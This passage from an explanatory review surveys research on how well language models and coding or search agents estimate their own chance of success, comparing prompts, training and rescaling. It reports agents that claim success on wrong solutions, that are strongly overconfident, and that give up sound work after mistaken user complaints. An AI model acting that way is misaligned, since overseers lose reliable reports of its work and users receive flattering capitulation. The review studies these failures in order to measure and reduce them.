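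An accuracy of 81% is still short of the 90% target. The model also may not need to apply the threshold itself. He et al. compared their trained threshold with a method that trains a model to state a confidence number and uses a program to discard every answer below the threshold. On a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, pooled over all questions, the trained threshold scored higher in the larger model (0.261 against 0.236) and lower in the smaller one (0.214 against 0.235). For anyone who already gets a decent confidence number from a model, comparing it with a cutoff outside the model is simpler and avoids the errors GPT-4o and Gemma made.

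### Training the judgment itself

Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem and handing it over. They had each model try every training question five times to see which ones it could solve, then rewarded it for predicting this correctly before it started. Their score weights both choices equally, so a model that attempts everything does badly. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 with the prompt alone to 0.80 after training on mathematics, and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science.

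Training by reward left Qwen3-4B's accuracy at mathematics intact. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it to write the correct choice with no reasoning, it learned to assess its mathematical ability, but the same training reduced its accuracy to 13% of the original level.

Repeated sampling almost matches this result without any training. Measuring the agreement among five answers scored 0.78 on the same mathematics test, once the researchers had used graded questions to choose the cutoff. But it requires five full solutions, while the trained model needs about 151 tokens and gives its judgment before solving the problem. Methods that used only the question and no training scored at most 0.57. Training helps here mostly by providing a judgment in advance with little computation, which matters to a company deciding whether to send a question to a more expensive model.

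Other training targets the stated number. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had a model give one rating before reasoning and another after answering. They rewarded the early rating for matching the share of its attempts that succeeded on that question, and the late one for matching whether this particular answer was right. These are the results for the late rating in their 7-billion-parameter model, which trained only on math problems:

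| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems like those in training | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

Accuracy barely changed on the math problems, but discrimination improved considerably. The results in the math row are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of the model to report.

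The gain in discrimination didn't carry over to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The ECE fell by more than three-quarters but the AUROC stayed the same, as would happen if the model became less confident on every question. A 30-billion-parameter model's AUROC on that set did improve, from 0.626 to 0.731. On the math problems, one rival method that Finlay and colleagues tested on the larger model had almost the best ECE, 0.023, but an AUROC of only 0.508.

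Obscure facts remain hard for trained models too. Finlay and colleagues' smaller model got about 5% of SimpleQA right and was still very overconfident after training. On a checked version of the same test, He and colleagues' larger model missed its accuracy targets by an average of 37 points, the same as the model trained only to answer correctly. Their larger model declined more often, which raised its score from −0.309 to −0.132, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

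## Can prompts make an agent judge its own work better?

Prompts can make an agent less overconfident about its work, but there is little evidence that they make it much better at recognizing its failures. An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or search the web. The best-studied remedy is to have the model look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. This seems to have helped two of the three models tested pick out failures, but in the third it only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount.

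Researchers can ask an agent for a confidence estimate at more points than a quiz question allows: before it starts, while it is working or after it has finished. By the end, the model can see what it tried and what happened, which ought to help, but that record can also mislead it. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents working in business software almost always reported success, even when their solution was wrong. The software returned an error if the agent misspelled a field name, but usually not if it made a poor business decision or broke a company policy. An agent that treats the absence of errors as success will miss these bad decisions and policy violations.

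### Asking before, during and after

The main experiment is by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent has to change an existing software project, on average by 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models at the end of 2025, attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but could not run it. There were four prompts:

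- **Before the work:** The agent explores the project and estimates the chance of success from the task description alone.
- **During the work:** It reads the first 25%, 50% or 75% of another agent's steps, considers whether the approach is sound, and looks for signs of confusion.
- **After the work:** It reviews the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimates whether the patch is correct.
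- **Bug-finding:** It reviews the same patch, but the prompt says "Your job is to find problems" and has it report flaws before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
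| ECE, before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With each of the three prompts in the table, every model greatly overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%.

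### Why might an estimate made before the work be better?

In all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review after it, but none of the differences is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The pattern is still interesting because the agent has less information before the work, and because the quiz method AFCE also improved calibration by asking for an estimate before any answers.

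Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the biggest risk as not knowing the exact name the browser engine uses for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

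Another possible explanation is that a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard the task is, rather than how well the particular attempt is going. Judging difficulty doesn't require seeing the attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained small Qwen agents to predict whether they would finish tasks in simulated households, text games and online shops. Training raised the AUROC of their step-by-step confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The trained household agent's confidence at the first step already predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. If larger models have the same weakness, showing them the finished work adds little that they can use.

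### Doubt that doesn't help

The agents' estimates of success fell as they worked, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three-quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell about equally on successful and failed attempts, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Claude's fell slightly more on successful attempts, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 after a quarter of the steps to 0.64 after half.

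The midway estimates also show that ECE can improve without the estimates getting better at identifying failures. After three-quarters of the steps, GPT's estimates had moved closer to the true success rate, and its ECE was 0.19, well below the 0.30 it achieved with the bug-finding prompt. Yet its AUROC was only 0.53. So the claim that the bug-finding prompt gives the best calibration holds only among estimates made before or after the work.

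### Does looking for bugs add information?

Compared with an ordinary review, the bug-finding prompt lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also increased the average review's length from 12.7 to 23.4 steps and its cost from $0.23 to $0.52.

There are two ways this could happen. The prompt might lower all estimates equally, like the blanket cut in the earlier worked example, or it might lower them more for bad patches, which would help someone decide which patches to check. Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't:

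| Drop in the average estimate, in points | Working patches | Failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for successful and failed patches, and its AUROC didn't improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed patches, and their AUROCs rose by 0.06 and 0.09. With only 22 and 27 successes to compare, these differences could still be due to chance.

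One example shows how the bug-finding prompt could add information. A patch for a library catalog added one line so that searches would fetch an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer called the change consistent with the surrounding code and was 85% confident in it. The bug-finding reviewer read more of the code to trace what happened to the identifier next, correctly found that another function would leave it out of the response, and was 25% confident in the patch.

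For GPT, rescaling did much better than the bug-finding prompt. The researchers applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve to graded results, to the estimates from the ordinary review. This lowered the ECE to 0.01. They don't say whether they fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, which would make the ECE look better than it is. Even if the ECE were 0.01 on new tasks, the rescaled estimates would be little help in choosing which patches to check. GPT's ordinary estimates hardly separated successes from failures, so a well-fitted curve has to move most of them close to the average success rate of 35%.

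Rescaling also requires graded tasks similar to the new ones. A team that has already run its agent on a hundred such tasks can rescale with little extra work, and should compare any prompt with the rescaled estimates. When the kind of task is too unfamiliar for a team to have these results, a prompt that lowers inflated estimates has some value even if it adds no information.

The Brier scores show that all these methods are far from producing useful probabilities. Stating a model's average success rate for every patch would give a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The bug-finding prompt gave worse scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

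Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimates made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two improved GPT's ECE from the ordinary review's 0.42 to 0.32, but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also some of the worst overconfidence. Someone who only wants to rank patches for checking might prefer the higher estimate, although the sample is too small to be confident of that.

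### Do models favor their own patches?

The researchers also tested whether models overrate patches because they recognize their own style. On 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. This preference may be partly justified, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini 22%. The estimates were too high in every combination, so a preference for one's own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

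Unlike in the tests of ownership bias, the reviewers here were always new agents, and the prompt called the work "the proposed patch". This setup already included, in effect, the remedy of moving the answer to a new chat, but the reviewers' estimates were still 34 to 55 points too high on average.

### Predicting success in advance

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a larger test of estimates made before the work. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They turned off reasoning in models that can reason before answering, because such a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before giving an estimate.

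All the models were overconfident, even though they were told that a failure after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling these tasks apart from the rest, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model improves when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. The model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one Python task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't, and the model learned the result before the next offer. The full history stayed in the conversation, which also included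 an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. They ran 512 different sequences.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was down to accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate, and its profits stayed near zero. Greater general ability didn't guarantee more learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, all the models still predicted on average that they would solve more than half the tasks.

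Profits rose although most models became only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks they could solve. The reason is in how the profit depends on the choices. If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfill and a share b of those it can't, and half are of each kind, then:

average profit per contract = (a − b) / 2

A model that accepts everything has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, however well its estimates rank the tasks. Suppose a model gives 90% to four solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones, and 70% to one solvable task and three unsolvable ones. It accepts any task it rates above 60%, so it takes all ten contracts and breaks even. If a few failures then make it lower every estimate by 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but the model now rejects the four lower-ranked tasks. It accepts the six rated 75%, succeeds on four, fails on two, and earns $2, or 20 cents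 per contract offered.

This is the best case for a blanket cut in confidence, which can greatly improve decisions when the model acts on a fixed cutoff and inflated estimates had put everything above it. Decisions also changed more than the drop in the estimates would suggest. Barkan and colleagues found that the models mostly accepted contracts when their estimated chance of success was above a consistent cutoff. The models were also risk averse, wanting more than an even chance before they would bet a dollar to win a dollar. Their estimates were already near the cutoff, so a small drop led them to decline many more contracts.

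### A written record of past mistakes

A prompt can supply the same kind of feedback in advance. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had models play a game of 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, stating a confidence c each time. The points for right and wrong answers were:

right: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. A transcript of the game, with a running note such as "OVERCONFIDENT", then came before every new question, followed by "Let's think step by step."

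The full method lowered the average ECE by 58%, but most of that came from the last sentence:

| Average of four models on three question sets | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 14 points, bringing it closer to the confidence the models already stated. Adding the record to reasoning lowered ECE by a further 0.036 but also slightly lowered AUROC, so the record seems mostly to have made models more cautious in general. By itself, the record improved discrimination in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, whose discrimination was close to chance, and reduced it in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B.

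The choice of scoring rule made little difference. The formula above rewards honest confidence, because the expected score is highest when c equals the chance of being right. Fang and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. The simpler rule doesn't reward honesty, although they say it does. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), so a player who is 60% sure does best by claiming maximum confidence. A record from this game still worked almost as well, with an ECE only 0.011 higher on average. The models probably reacted to being told that they were overconfident, with little effect from the incentive. Ten questions also worked about as well as 50.

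These were quiz questions, and nobody has tried the same record on agents doing long tasks. The contracts test is the closest, and its outcomes came from the model's own attempts at the same kind of work.

### When does seeing the work help?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set of software repairs. The agents could run code, and were prompted after every tool call to estimate how likely they were to succeed. The researchers instructed them that the accuracy of these estimates was what mattered.

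The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they failed. For several Sonnet models, it recovered when the prompt asked for a final estimate of the finished work. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

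Estimates rose during the work in Barkan's study but fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The prompts may explain part of the difference. In Kaddour's study, the agents making estimates midway through the work were outside observers instructed to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan's agents rated their own progress.

Newer agents judged their own work much better at the end of a web search. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on hard research questions that took a dozen to 30 steps on average. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The final rating had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above anything in the SWE-bench Pro study. Halfway through, no measure of confidence exceeded 0.60.

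The reason seems to be that agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the agent explicitly changed its approach at least once in 87% of searches, with phrases such as "let me try a different approach". A low confidence rating halfway through may refer to an idea the agent soon drops. By the last step, it has settled on an answer and has often seen a page that confirms or contradicts it. Compared with the first 70% of the search, confidence rose by 15 points on average when the final answer was right and fell by 6 when it was wrong.

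The ratings were still far too high as probabilities. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, with an ECE of 0.34. An operator can compensate by setting a high cutoff. Treating every final rating below 90% as a likely failure caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. Li and colleagues found that restarting the search after a low final rating gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

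Coding agents can also judge their work well at the end. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent runs commands on a computer and sees the output, three of these models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro study couldn't run any code, which may largely explain why their AUROCs after the work were so close to chance. But the models and tasks also differed, and Barkan's agents could run code but didn't consistently benefit from it. The most useful test would be to let the bug-finding reviewer run the program.

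A high AUROC can reflect the length of an attempt rather than the model's assessment of its own work, because failed attempts often run longer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied GPT-5.1's step-by-step ratings in a simulated household. The product predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt, but the number of steps alone reached 0.96 to 0.99. Asking for more self-assessment may also slightly lower the success rate. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the rate was 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt and 27.0% with the most elaborate one, though this difference could be due to chance.

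### Rating the parts instead of the whole

A patch can fail because of one missed case, so its overall chance of success is hard to judge. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had Gemini models rate separate claims about their work instead, such as "empty input returns an empty list". On software tasks, ratings of single requirements had much lower (better) Brier scores than ratings of whole patches.

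One version of the method needs no user. The model drafts an answer, lists two to four claims that must all be true for the answer to be right, and gives each a probability. It then rechecks the least certain claim and multiplies the probabilities to get its final confidence. These are the results for 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions:

| | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, rated claims | Brier, plain prompt | Brier, rated claims |
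|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4% | 14.4% | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 35.0% | 0.580 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.0% | 37.6% | 0.549 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.6% | 46.6% | 0.438 | 0.344 |

Overconfidence fell by 11 to 21 points. Some of that drop was inevitable, because three claims rated at 80% multiply to 51%, and the prompt also forbids a final confidence above 80% if any claim is below 85%. Bui doesn't report AUROC, so we don't know whether rating the claims helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones or only lowered their confidence. Even after the drop, all four models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for giving 50% confidence every time.

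When a model codes without a user, most of the gain comes from ordinary habits such as reviewing its changes. On 30 software tasks, Gemini 4 Argon solved 16 with the plain prompt, 21 when told to review its changes before submitting, and 22 with the full method. On a set of short command-line tasks, its success rate fell from 45% to 33% with the full method, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

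The other version protects an agent's judgment from a user's complaint. When a user objected to a patch without naming a fault, the agents became less confident that they had met each requirement, and the drop was about as large for requirements they had met as for those they hadn't, another uniform shift. Bui therefore had agents write down their claims and ratings before they saw the user's reply, along with rules for when to keep the work and when to check it.

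Recording claims before reading a complaint was tested on finished reports and calculations. In 75 trials, agents received a mistaken complaint about a sound draft, and in 25 they received a valid complaint about a flawed one. With the plain prompt, they spoiled 55% of the sound drafts. When they recorded claims before reading the complaint, they spoiled 12% and still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed drafts. When they wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45% of the sound drafts.

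A much shorter instruction, to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence, may work nearly as well. In another run of the same trials, agents spoiled 35 of the 75 sound drafts with the plain prompt, 4 with the short instruction, and none with the full record. On exam questions where half of the users' hints were valid, agents with the record scored at most three percentage points higher than those with the short instruction. The score gave equal weight to resisting bad hints and accepting good ones.
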